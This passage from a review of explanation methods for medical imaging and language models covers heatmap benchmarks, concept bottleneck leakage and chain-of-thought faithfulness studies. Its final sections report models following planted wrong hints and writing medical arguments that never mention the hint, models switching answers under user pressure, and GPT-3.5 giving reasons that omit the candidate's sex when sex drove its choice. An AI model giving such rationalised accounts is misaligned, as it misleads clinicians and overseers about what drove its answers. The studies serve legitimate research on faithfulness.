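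They started with 6,170 findings that experts had marked with boxes in three public datasets, called ImaGenome, VinDR-CXR and PadChest-GR. They turned each finding into a question of the form "Is there evidence of [finding] in the image?" For each vision-language model, they kept a question only if it passed three steps:

1. The model answers correctly.
2. RadEdit erases the finding inside the expert's boxes, and the answer flips.
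3. RadEdit edits everything outside the boxes, and the answer stays the same.

The flip shows that the model's answer depended on something inside the boxes. Editing the background guards against models that change their answer after any edit. Xiong and colleagues did this with six models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. They used only open models because some heatmap methods need access to a model's internal calculations. Each model answered once with a plain yes or no and once after step-by-step reasoning. This left 3,940 samples, 1,880 without reasoning and 2,060 with it.

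The paper's percentages imply that only about one in ten correct answers passed the two editing steps. Without reasoning, the general-purpose model Gemma3-4B answered 85% of the ImaGenome questions correctly, but only 3% of the questions passed all three steps. The medically trained MedGemma-4B answered 58% correctly, but 20% of the questions passed all three steps. Every question is about a finding that experts had marked, so the correct answer is always yes. Gemma's higher accuracy may therefore partly reflect a tendency to answer yes.

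A correct answer can fail the filter without relying on a shortcut, though. The answer may have had a second, legitimate basis, or RadEdit may have left traces of the finding. Xiong and colleagues also note that the filter may exclude answers based on signs that involve the whole image, such as the width of the heart relative to the chest.

They then compared the regions marked by 11 existing methods with the expert boxes. The table gives the intersection over union for several of these methods and a new one, MedFocus, on answers without reasoning.

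| Method | ImaGenome | PadChest-GR | VinDR-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39% | 23% | 8% |
| Model names the region, second model outlines it | 38% | 22% | 8% |
| Grad-CAM | 34% | 20% | 9% |
| Occlusion | 22% | 21% | 14% |
| Integrated gradients | 12% | 13% | 9% |
| MedFocus | 54% | 33% | 15% |

Gradient-weighted attention combines gradients with attention weights, which are numbers inside the model that control how strongly each part of the input affects the processing of the others. Its lead over the other existing methods on ImaGenome is misleading because it effectively marked the whole image. It covered 99.9% of the area in the expert boxes, but only 39% of what it marked was inside them. Marking the entire X-ray would cover 100% of the boxes, and its overlap score would be the share of the image they take up, which is about 39% on ImaGenome. Grad-CAM scored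 lower than that. On ImaGenome and PadChest-GR, none of the 11 methods scored higher than marking the whole image would. The boxes in VinDR-CXR are much smaller, so marking everything scores only 8% there, and occlusion did best of the existing methods.

Xiong and colleagues conclude that existing methods often fail to identify the evidence the models use. The scores are weaker support for this than they seem, because intersection over union is lower when a heatmap covers only part of the box. On ImaGenome, 60% of the area that occlusion marked was inside the boxes, but the marked area covered only 37% of the box area. A faithful heatmap could score the same if the model used only part of the box, and the filter does not rule this out.

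The conversion from heatmaps to boxes also favoured narrow regions, because it started from the top tenth of each map's non-zero scores. Xiong and colleagues therefore used 144 other questions to choose a separate cut-off for each method and model. This raised the average for integrated gradients from 13% to 26%, and for occlusion from 20% to 26%. But the average for gradient-weighted attention, weighted by the number of samples, is also about 26%, so even the tuned methods were no better than marking everything.

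### How MedFocus works

MedFocus gives up on pixels and asks which part of the anatomy mattered. It uses 11 clinical concepts from ImaGenome, including each lung, the outline of the heart and the collarbones. The method has four steps:

1. Find the regions in the new X-ray by matching it to a normal one with known outlines. The program calculates the cheapest way to move the brightness of the normal image onto the new one, and each outline moves with the brightness inside it. Some brightness may appear or vanish, because disease changes the tissue. A second model then refines the edges.
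2. Black out a rectangle around one region, and repeat for every region and for four pairs, such as both lungs.
3. Measure how much each change lowers the probability of the model's original answer.
4. Report the region or pair with the largest drop.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each a probability. For region c, the drop is

Δ(c) = Σₜ max(0, log p(yₜ | original X-ray) − log p(yₜ | X-ray without c))

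where yₜ is the t-th token of the original answer. Both probabilities also depend on the question and the tokens before yₜ. Suppose the answer is the single token "yes", with a probability of 0.90. If blacking out the left lung lowers this to 0.45, the drop is log 2, or about 0.69. If blacking out the heart lowers it to 0.80, the drop is about 0.12, so MedFocus reports the left lung. When no region lowers the probability by more than a quarter, the method concludes that no single region drove the answer and marks the whole image.

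Long answers cross the threshold more easily. The formula adds up every fall in probability and ignores every rise, so small fluctuations accumulate. In a 100-token answer, an average drop of 0.003 per token is enough. Xiong and colleagues found that MedFocus rarely returned nothing when models reasoned step by step. They suggest that reasoning leads models to rely more consistently on relevant anatomy, but the length of the answers could also explain the result.

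### How strong the MedFocus result is

MedFocus beat every other method on all three datasets, though by widely varying margins. On ImaGenome it scored 54%, 15 points more than marking the whole image. Part of this lead may come from the choice of regions. ImaGenome supplies the 11 regions, the 16 normal X-rays that MedFocus uses for matching, and 804 of the 1,880 samples without reasoning. The normal X-rays don't reveal any answers, since every question is about an abnormal X-ray. But a method that can only mark ImaGenome's regions has an advantage if the reference boxes follow the same anatomy. Even marking the whole image when no region matters gets a respectable score on ImaGenome.

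The other datasets are a fairer test. MedFocus still led by 10 points on PadChest-GR, so shared regions cannot explain its whole advantage. On VinDR-CXR it scored 15%, against 14% for occlusion. It covered 80% of the area in the boxes, but only 16% of the area it marked was inside them, probably because the regions on its list are too large. If a model relies on a small nodule, MedFocus can at best mark the lung around it. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding finer regions.

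They also ran a test that does not depend on expert boxes. On a subset of the samples, they blacked out the region MedFocus had chosen and, separately, a rectangle of the same size elsewhere in the image. The average probability of the original answer was 0.22 with the chosen region blacked out and 0.57 with the other rectangle blacked out. This is direct evidence that the chosen regions mattered more than others of the same size, but it is somewhat circular, because MedFocus chooses a region by blacking out regions and looking for the largest drop. A more independent check would be to repaint the chosen region with RadEdit and see whether the answer flips.

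Xiong and colleagues tried using RadEdit in MedFocus instead of black rectangles, but the average overlap with the expert boxes fell from 38% to 32%, so they kept the rectangles. That choice favours agreement with the experts, but leaves it unclear whether the model was reacting only to the missing anatomy or partly to a strange black shape.

### Wrong answers and shortcuts

MedGround-Bench includes only cases where the model was right and needed the region the expert had marked. In these cases, locating the disease is almost the same task as explaining the model. A detector like those Arun and colleagues trained would probably score well despite having no connection to the vision-language model, so a high score can't establish that a method is faithful. Xiong and colleagues do report that, on answers the filter had rejected, MedFocus agreed less with the experts and more often found no region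 that mattered. This suggests that its output depends on the model as well as the disease, but nobody knows which regions it should have marked in those cases.

A case where the model relied on the letter code would not get into the benchmark, because erasing the opacity would not change the answer and the case would fail the second step. MedFocus could not identify the code either, because none of its 11 regions is a corner of the image. Occlusion could, because its patch moves across the whole image, including the corner. Occlusion may therefore be more useful for checking a model for shortcuts, even though it scored lower.

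Xiong and colleagues leave out wrong answers because there is no reliable reference region for them. But a doctor who suspects the system is wrong has the most to gain from knowing what caused the error. Researchers could test heatmaps for wrong answers by using RadEdit to erase the region the heatmap marks, instead of one marked by an expert. If a heatmap correctly marks a skin fold that led the model to predict pneumonia, repainting the fold as normal tissue should change the answer. The test would have to penalise large regions, or a heatmap that covered the whole X-ray would nearly always pass.

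## Skin and joint images classified through clinical concepts

A heatmap shows only which parts of an image a network used. If the marked part of a mole photo contains both an irregular pigment pattern and a ruler mark, a dermatologist can't tell which one affected the network's answer. Some researchers therefore build concept bottleneck models, which first score named clinical concepts and then calculate an answer from those scores alone.

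### Grading knee X-rays from named findings

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested the design on 36,369 knee X-rays. The task was to predict the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, which measures the severity of osteoarthritis, here on a scale from 0 to 3. One network scores ten findings, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. A second, much smaller network turns those scores into a grade:

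ĉ = g(x) and ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here x is the X-ray, ĉ is the list of ten scores and ŷ is the predicted grade. The second network, f, never receives the X-ray. Training requires X-rays that radiologists have labelled with the findings and the grade, but the trained model needs only the X-ray.

Koh and colleagues trained the two networks in three ways. Independent training fits g to the X-rays and f to the radiologists' own findings. Sequential training fits g first, then fits f to the scores that g produces. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

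Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ]

where L_Y penalises wrong grades, L_C penalises wrong findings, and λ sets how much the findings count.

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. The root mean square error, which counts large mistakes more heavily, was 0.418 for joint and sequential training, 0.435 for independent training and 0.441 for an ordinary network. Knee grading is a favourable case, though, because radiologists use these same findings to assign the grade. On a task with 200 bird species and 112 listed attributes, the jointly trained model got 19.9% of photographs wrong and an ordinary network got 17.5% wrong.

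A clinician who disagrees with a finding can change its score and see the new grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing the model's scores with the radiologists' recorded findings. Correcting two findings lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. No clinician took part, and the simulation treated every recorded finding as correct. The change in grade also shows only how the model works. Koh and colleagues note that swelling, for example, could help a model predict arthritis without causing the disease.

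### How a score carries extra information

The ten scores are a complete and faithful explanation only if each one represents just the concept it is labeled with. Scores often carry extra information, because a decimal number can hold more than a yes or a no. Researchers call this leakage.

Suppose bone spurs are the only finding on the list, but a knee is severe only if it has both a spur and a narrowed joint. Training the two networks together rewards correct grades, so the first network, g, may learn to give spurs a higher score when the joint is narrow. The second network then grades any knee with a spur score above 0.8 as severe.

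| Knee | Spur score | Model's grade | Grade after a clinician enters the true finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spur and narrowed joint | 0.95 | Severe | Severe |
| Spur only | 0.60 | Mild | Severe (wrong) |
| Neither | 0.05 | Mild | Mild |

With a cut-off of 0.5 for "present", the model is right about every spur and every grade. If the three kinds of knee are equally common, someone who knew only whether there was a spur could grade at most two-thirds of them correctly. The model's explanation for the first knee is "bone spur", which leaves out the narrowing. When a clinician confirms the spur in the second knee, the software raises the spur's score from 0.60 to 1, which wrongly changes the grade to severe.

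In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) produced this effect with artificial data. The label depended on three independent yes-or-no concepts, but the model's concept list included only two of them. The model still reached an AUC of 0.999, while a network given the true values of those two concepts reached 0.875.

The knee models also leaked information. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) retrained them once for each of the ten findings, with only that finding in the bottleneck. They then compared the retrained models' errors with those of a model that received the radiologists' findings but no X-ray.

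| Model | Error with one finding | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Radiologists' findings, no X-ray | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |

A jointly trained model that used only one finding was nearly as accurate as one that used all ten. It was also far more accurate than the true value of that finding alone would allow, so its score for the finding must have encoded much of the grade.

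Leakage can also occur without joint training. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a network to score handwritten digits as "four" or "five", using data that contained neither. They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two scores. Because no image showed a four or a five, the second network's accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. The scores reflected how closely each digit resembled a four or a five, which gives some information about what the digit is.

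### Detecting and reducing leakage

Ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal leakage. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) trained two models on computer-generated shapes, and both identified the concepts and the labels almost perfectly. When the true concepts replaced the models' own concept scores, one model stayed accurate, but the other's accuracy fell to 67 percentage points below that of a classifier trained on the true concepts. Parisini and colleagues treat poor performance after this replacement as proof of leakage in a basic bottleneck model, but good performance does not rule leakage out.

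They also measure it directly, for each concept:

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

H(y) is the uncertainty about the label y. I(ĉ; y) is how much of that uncertainty the model's score ĉ removes, and I(c; y) is how much the true concept c removes. In the bone spur example, the score removes all of it and the true concept removes 27%, so the leakage is 0.73. Across eight datasets, the correlation between this measure and the accuracy lost through correction ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. It was weakest on images of skin lesions, the only medical dataset of the eight.

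A leakage score near zero can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, and the one with the lowest leakage scored 0.0017 because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. Its concept scores therefore don't explain the prediction. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) checks for leakage differently, by retraining a model after giving each image the concept labels of another image. The concept labels then contain no information about the image, so a model that still predicts well must be leaking. A design that learns its concepts without expert labels leaked strongly in these tests.

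The simplest remedy is to round every score to yes or no. In the example, both knees with spurs would score 1, and the second network could not distinguish them. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together capture a surprising amount of information about the image. Independent training does not reward leakage. It reduced accuracy only slightly on knees but raised the error rate on birds to 24.0%. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead adds a training penalty for scores that carry extra information about the label.

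These remedies keep out evidence that is missing from the concept list, but they don't replace it. Adding joint narrowing to the list would be better, but someone first has to notice that it is missing. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) warns that restricting some models to their listed concepts can make their predictions substantially worse. Developers can add a separate path from the image to the answer, but Koh and colleagues point out that users then can't cleanly change one concept, because the added path may also carry information about it.

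Recent medical work tests corrections more carefully. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, studied models that classify breast lesions on ultrasound using six standard descriptors, such as the lesion's margin and orientation. They separated the corrections that made the diagnosis worse from those that improved it:

average loss after correction = average loss before + harm − useful gain

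The experiments compared training for the average correction with training for the worst one. From the same starting predictions, worst-case training reduced harm in all 21 comparisons, but it reduced the useful gain by more, so the corrected diagnoses were worse than with average-case training. A low harm score means little on its own, because a model that ignored every correction would cause no harm.

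This experiment tests whether the concepts affect the diagnosis by changing them and measuring the result, but it can't establish that they are the whole reason for the diagnosis. The ultrasound models represent each concept as a list of numbers, and Parisini and colleagues found that leakage is inherent to this design. *Certified, Not Explained* (2026) uses a stricter design that calculates a malignancy score only from the probabilities of six radiologist-rated concepts, although those probabilities can still carry extra information.

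### What skin classifiers rely on

Many skin cancer classifiers have no bottleneck, so researchers have to work out afterwards which concepts the classifiers use. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) audited five classifiers, including two smartphone apps. For each one, they trained an image generator to redraw a picture of a skin lesion in two versions, one that the classifier rated benign and one malignant, using only changes that moved the classifier's output in the intended direction.

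Two dermatologists then compared thousands of these images without knowing which version a classifier had rated malignant. They chose the version that looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words. The most common difference was darker pigment in the lesion, which usually raised the classifiers' malignancy ratings, as it would a dermatologist's. The number of colours also affected the ratings, and some classifiers used irregular pigment networks.

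The classifiers also responded to the surrounding skin, including its hair, texture and colour. DeGrave and colleagues tested the effect of colour by shifting the tint of 20,260 real images. A pinker tint made the classifier DeepDerm rate lesions as more benign and the app Scanoma rate them as more malignant, so a change of lighting could alter the results of either. A heatmap would be unlikely to reveal this because the tint covers the whole image.

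The malignant versions of ordinary photographs consistently had darker surrounding skin. The effect was most prominent in a classifier trained only on light skin. DeGrave and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was skin tone or lighting, since the generator may change both together. Either would be a problem for patients with dark skin.

Colour was the only attribute they could check separately, because no reliable tool could add or remove a feature such as a pigment network without changing anything else. The evidence for the other attributes is weaker, since a pair of images can differ in several ways at once. How often dermatologists noticed an attribute is also a poor measure of how much it affected the output, because they may miss a subtle change with a large effect or a pattern they have no words for.

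### Explanations in dermatologists' terms

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that uses dermatologists' terms. Its network detects features from a list, such as grey patterns or thick branched lines, and the system diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two melanoma features. It then names the features and outlines them on the image. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on melanomas and on moles) was 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary network.

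The final step is easy to verify because anyone can count the features, but it is harder to establish whether the network detected each feature for the right reason. Its Grad-CAM maps overlapped more with clinicians' outlines than the ordinary network's did (0.48 against 0.39, where 1 is perfect overlap). But Chanda and colleagues had trained the network to make its maps match dermatologists' outlines, so the greater overlap is weak evidence of faithfulness.

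They then asked 116 clinicians to diagnose images in three phases: without AI, with the AI's diagnosis, and with its diagnosis and explanation.

| | No AI | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The AI's diagnosis improved clinicians' accuracy, but the extra 0.9 points with explanations could easily be chance. Explanations increased clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the system by about 18%. Chanda and colleagues welcome these increases because they may encourage doctors to adopt such systems. They are less welcome if clinicians also accept more wrong advice, as the last row suggests they might, although that increase was not statistically significant. In a later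 study of 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), explanations raised accuracy by a statistically significant 2.8 points over AI without explanations, so the benefit may be real, though it is small.

Another problem was that the list of features included "melanoma simulator", meaning a mole that looks like a melanoma. This was the system's most common explanation for ordinary moles. One dermatologist, who had labelled all 3,611 images, chose it for most of the moles. The labellers knew the diagnoses, and it is hard to see how anyone could apply this label without knowing that the lesion was harmless. The label restates the diagnosis more than it describes a visible finding, and many of the clinicians in the study disagreed with it.

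### Features that researchers name afterwards

Sparse autoencoders offer a way to find concepts without writing a list first. Inside a network, an image becomes a list of numbers, each of which usually mixes several patterns. A sparse autoencoder rewrites this list, x, as a longer list of features, z, most of which are zero:

z = max(0, Wx + b) and x̂ = Vz + d

Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zₖ. The first term trains the features to reconstruct the original numbers, and the second keeps most features at or near zero. *SCALE* (2026), which aims to explain cancer diagnoses from microscope slides, turns 1,536 numbers per image tile into 12,288 features and treats each feature as a candidate concept. *Mammo-SAE* (2025) applies the technique to a classifier that looks for suspicious calcium deposits on mammograms.

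Someone still has to name the features a sparse autoencoder learns. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) gives a vision-language model the images that activate a feature most strongly and asks for a description. The description can be plausible but wrong, because the images may share something it misses. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, 2026) checks names using pairs of non-medical images that differ in only one attribute. If a feature is correctly named for that attribute, it should respond to the change. Autoencoders with more features sometimes did worse on this test.

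A correctly named feature may still not affect the diagnosis. A bottleneck model has to use its concepts, but an autoencoder describes a network that may not use the feature at all. *PSF-Med* (2026) used an autoencoder to study why MedGemma changes its answers when someone rewords the question, and chose the layer that best predicted those changes. That choice rests on correlation, whereas a causal test has to change a feature inside the model and measure the effect on the answer. *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (2026) makes changes of this kind, known as steering, in medical vision-language models.

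### What a fixed vocabulary leaves out

A clinician can check a fixed list of concepts against the image. If a model reports a bone spur and there isn't one, a radiologist can see the mistake and correct it, which is much harder with an unnamed feature or a patch of colour. The check fails when the finding is present but something else triggered the score. If a pink tint led a skin classifier to detect "grey patterns" in a lesion that happened to have them, the explanation would look right but omit the tint, much as MedFocus would miss the letter code on an X-ray. DeGrave and colleagues discovered the effect of tint because their dermatologists could write down anything they noticed.

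A list of clinical concepts also prevents a model from reporting useful patterns that clinicians have not yet recognised. Chanda and colleagues accept this limitation because doctors can verify familiar features. That seems reasonable for knees, where the listed findings almost determine the grade, and it supports Rudin's preference for readable models there. It is less clear for melanoma, where two clinicians explaining the same lesion chose features that overlapped by only 0.28 on average, about the same as the overlap between a clinician and the AI (0.27). If experts disagree this much about which features are present, a clinician who "corrects" the model may only be replacing its output with another debatable judgment.

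## Stated reasoning on medical exam questions

Unlike a concept bottleneck model, which has to calculate its answer from the findings it lists, a language model can name a finding in its explanation even if its answer doesn't depend on it. To test how often the answer does depend on the findings named, researchers mostly use MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. Many of the questions describe an invented patient and ask for a diagnosis or the next step in treatment. Each has one accepted answer, so a researcher can delete a symptom, ask again and see at once whether the model picks a different option.

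### Removing the evidence that a model quotes

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave 100 MedQA questions to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the newest public models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the time. Their first experiment adapts a redaction test by Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, who had concluded that the answer depends on the model, the task and the type of explanation. It works like this:

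1. The model answers the question and lists up to five reasoning steps. Each step has a reason and a phrase copied word for word from the question.
2. The researchers replace one of the copied phrases in the question with the word "REDACTED".
3. The model answers the redacted question from scratch.
4. The researchers repeat this for every step and count a step as causal if removing its phrase changed the answer.

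One question describes a six-month-old boy with repeated bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair and white blood cells that contain large pockets of microbes. The answer is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited immune disorder. In its three steps, the model quoted the infections, the skin and hair, and the blood cells.

Across all the questions, only 10% to 12% of the steps were causal. Afolabi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models often rationalise, but their test never edits the written reasoning. After each redaction, the model writes new reasoning about a slightly different question. The result therefore shows whether the model needed the quoted evidence, and would be the same if the model had used that evidence without writing about it.

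The redaction can also fail to remove the evidence. In the example, the researchers blanked out "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still said that the boy had been in hospital several times "due to his bacterial infections". In that case, an unchanged answer is weak evidence about whether the model used that information. A visible gap in the question might also change the answer by itself, which would cause the opposite error. Afolabi and colleagues cite Madsen and colleagues' evidence that redaction marks do little harm, but accept that they cannot rule out this effect.

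### Did the removals help more than they harmed?

The published figures do not support Afolabi and colleagues' further claim that removing steps improved the models' predictions more often than it harmed them, which would mean that the models did better without the evidence they cited. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* repeats a weaker version, that removals helped about as often as they harmed, which the figures do not support either.

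The claim comes from comparing two rates. The damage rate is the share of removals that made a right answer wrong, and the rescue rate is the share that made a wrong answer right. The rescue rate was higher for all three models. But the models had far more right answers than wrong ones, so each rate has to be multiplied by the number of questions it applies to.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
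|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers at the start | 92 | 86 | 89 |
| Damage rate | 5% | 11% | 9% |
| Wrong answers at the start | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| Rescue rate | 31% | 14% | 22% |
| Harmful changes per 100 removals | 4.6 | 9.5 | 8.0 |
| Helpful changes per 100 removals | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The last two rows are arithmetic from the rates in the paper's appendix, with every question counted equally. For GPT-5, 5% of 92 is 4.6 and 31% of 8 is about 2.5. Harmful changes outnumber helpful ones for every model, by nearly five to one for Claude. Accuracy points the same way, since it fell by 2 points for GPT-5, 8 for Claude and 5 for Gemini, and it would have risen if removals had mostly helped. (The main text of the paper gives Claude's fall as 1 point, but the appendix gives 8, which fits the other figures.)

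The rescue rates are probably high because a model that gets a question wrong is often unsure of the answer, so almost any change to the question may tip it towards another option. GPT-5's figures imply that more than half of the removals changed its answer on the eight questions it had got wrong, compared with 5% on the other 92. Some of those answers might have changed even if the researchers had repeated the question unaltered, but they did not test this.

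### When several findings each suffice

Even a perfectly faithful explanation can do badly on this test. *Towards Transparent Reasoning* (McMillan, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) reprints a MedQA question about a 13-year-old boy with thigh pain. The X-ray shows damaged bone covered by several layers of new bone, and a biopsy shows small round blue cells. The diagnosis is Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, and both findings point to it.

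Suppose a model chooses Ewing sarcoma whenever it finds layered bone or blue cells, and otherwise chooses osteosarcoma, another bone cancer. If it finds both signs and cites them to explain its answer, the explanation is correct.

| Removed from the question | Model's answer | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Layered new bone | Ewing sarcoma | Not causal |
| Small round blue cells | Ewing sarcoma | Not causal |
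| Both | Osteosarcoma | Single removals never try this |

The explanation scores zero out of two. A second model that gave the same explanation, but had memorised the question and ignored both findings, would also score zero, although its explanation would be false. Removing both findings at once distinguishes the two models, because only the first changes its answer.

Exam questions often contain several clues to the same answer, which could explain many of the steps that Afolabi and colleagues found not to be causal. They accept that removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound, and they recommend removing several together. This can require many tests, since five steps have 31 possible combinations. Shapley values average over such combinations and would give each finding in the example half the credit. A check that needs fewer tests is to delete everything except the findings the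 model cited. If the answer stays the same, the cited findings were at least enough to produce it.

### Editing the reasoning itself

To test a model's written reasoning, researchers have to change the reasoning and keep the question the same. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models this way on 200 questions from each of four medical question sets, including MedQA. The researchers removed the final answer from a model's reasoning and damaged the rest, for instance by cutting off the second half, deleting a step or replacing a key word. The model then continued from the damaged text.

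The median change in accuracy was about zero, and 11 of the 14 models stayed within 1.6 points of their original score. The nine general and medical open models also did about as well when they answered without writing any reasoning. This is better evidence than the redaction test that the written steps don't produce the answer, at least for the models tested, 11 of which were small (7 to 14 billion parameters).

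One limit of this experiment, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge, is that the models could still read the question, so they could ignore the damaged text and work out the answer again. Accuracy also stays the same if as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. And if a model can answer a question without writing anything down, it doesn't need the written steps. They might matter more in a long dosage calculation or a difficult diagnosis.

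Xu and colleagues also edited the questions. In one, they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness", but Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about the acute illness and chose the same drug. They made similar changes to patients' age and sex, the severity of symptoms, and whether a finding was present. In 72.9% of these cases, the reasoning did not mention the new detail and the answer stayed the same. This figure is their main measure of how disconnected the reasoning is.

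The 72.9% figure seems too harsh because it mixes real failures with harmless omissions. Two doctors checked 197 of the edited questions and found that the original answer remained defensible in 98.5% of them, so the models usually had no reason to change it. A faithful explanation can leave out a patient's age if it has no effect on the answer. The mountain sickness case is a real failure because the model misreported the question.

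Xu and colleagues are more careful about what their results mean for faithfulness. They call reasoning "decorative" if it does not cause the answer, and "unfaithful" only if it misdescribes what caused the answer. Decorative reasoning can still be faithful, since a model could settle on an answer first and then report its reasons correctly. Their tests show only that the reasoning is often decorative.

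### Planted hints

In all these experiments, researchers have to work out what caused the answer. They can avoid this by adding a cause themselves and checking whether the explanation mentions it. Afolabi and colleagues added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to each of their 100 questions, once with the right option and once with a wrong one.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
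|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a hint | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| Accuracy with a wrong hint | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Chose the wrong option in the hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Mentioned the wrong hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |

The models learn in training to do what users tell them, so it is not very surprising that they followed the hints. Their explanations are more worrying, because GPT-5 and Gemini wrote medical arguments for wrong answers that they mostly would not have given without the hint, and they never mentioned the hint. This is the clearest evidence of rationalisation in the study, since the researchers know what changed the answer.

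Claude was more open, but it followed about 80% of the wrong hints both when it mentioned them and when it didn't. In 39 of the 100 cases, it followed a wrong hint without mentioning it. It mentioned none of the right hints, although they raised its accuracy from 89% to 100%. A doctor who saw only those explanations would overestimate how well the model could do without hints.

The counts of mentions could be somewhat low. The researchers searched for phrases such as "based on the hint" and could have missed subtler admissions. They also asked for only two to four sentences of reasoning, which leaves little room for an admission.

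Another experiment used a subtler cue. The researchers gave the models three solved examples in which the right answer was always option B, then a question whose right answer was not B. The models chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. None of their explanations mentioned the position of the answers, but this isn't evidence about faithfulness, because the cue had no visible effect to report. Gemini's accuracy rose from 87% to 97% in this condition but fell to 80% when B was right, so differences of several points in this study may be unrelated to the cue.

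Ji, Guo and colleagues, in *MedOmni-45°*, tested a wider range of hints on seven models and 1,804 questions. They used seven kinds of hint, including a suggestion from the user, an appeal to clinical guidelines, a highlighted option and a reference to the model's own earlier response. Each hint came in two versions that favoured different options. They measured two things:

sycophancy = share of hinted questions on which the model switches to the suggested option

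faithfulness = share of those switches in which the reasoning mentions the hint

The paper's printed formula for faithfulness divides by the number of hinted questions instead of the number of switches. If a model switched its answer on 20 of 100 hinted questions and mentioned the hint in 10 of those 20, it would score 10% by the printed formula and 50% by the definition above. The results must use the definition above, which matches one of the paper's captions, because QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, scored up to 84%. To get that score by the printed formula, it would have had to switch on at least 84% of the questions, but it resisted hints better than average.

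GPT-4o scored only 20% to 30%, although it was among the models that resisted hints best. Scores also varied with the kind of hint. They averaged below 10% when the hint was part of structured information or referred to the model's earlier response, and were much higher when it appealed to guidelines. A result from one kind of hint, such as the blunt one Afolabi and colleagues used, may therefore not hold for others.

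Ji and colleagues misread one of their own results. On 500 questions from the public MedMCQA set, the correlation between faithfulness and resistance to hints was −0.72. They write that models that follow hints more also tend to be less faithful, but a negative correlation means the opposite. The models that resisted more hints were less likely to mention the ones they followed. Neither conclusion is secure, because the comparison included only six models and the correlation was close to zero on the other 1,304 questions.

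Hint tests also cover only one kind of influence, the planted hint. A model's stated reasoning may mention that it followed a hint and still omit an ordinary influence, such as the patient's sex. *Lie to Me* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness about planted hints from faithfulness in general.

### Comparing stated reasons with measured effects

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, developed a method for detecting ordinary influences on a model's answers. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job. It chose a 26-year-old woman over a 54-year-old man in 74% of trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' sexes and changed nothing else, it chose the woman, now the 54-year-old, in 70% of trials. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never mentioned sex.

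The method compares how much each detail of a question affects the answer with how often the explanations cite it:

1. A second language model lists the details in the question, such as the patient's age, symptoms and test results.
2. It rewrites the question once for each detail, changing or removing that detail and leaving the rest alone.
3. The model under test answers the original and every rewritten version 50 times.
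4. The second model reads the explanations and records which details they present as reasons.

Step 3 gives the effect of each detail C:

effect(C) = Σ P(y | edited) × log [ P(y | edited) / P(y | original) ]

The sum runs over the answer options y, and P is the probability that the model chooses an option. The method averages over multiple edits of the same detail. Suppose the model originally chooses A 90% of the time and B 10%. If removing a symptom changes this to 80% and 20%, the effect is 0.04. If removing the symptom changes this to 50% each, the effect is 0.51.

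Step 4 gives the share of explanations that cite C. The model's faithfulness on a question is the correlation between the details' effects and their citation rates. It is 1 if citation rates rise exactly in line with effects, and negative if the explanations tend to cite details with smaller effects more often. A single question has few details, so Matton and colleagues fit a statistical model to all the questions together, assuming that similar details have effects of similar size.

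Collecting 50 answers to every version can separate a real effect from random variation far better than a single repeat can. It can also detect a small change in probability when the most common answer stays the same. But if two findings are each sufficient for the same answer, changing either one alone would still have no effect, so Matton and colleagues suggest changing several details at once.

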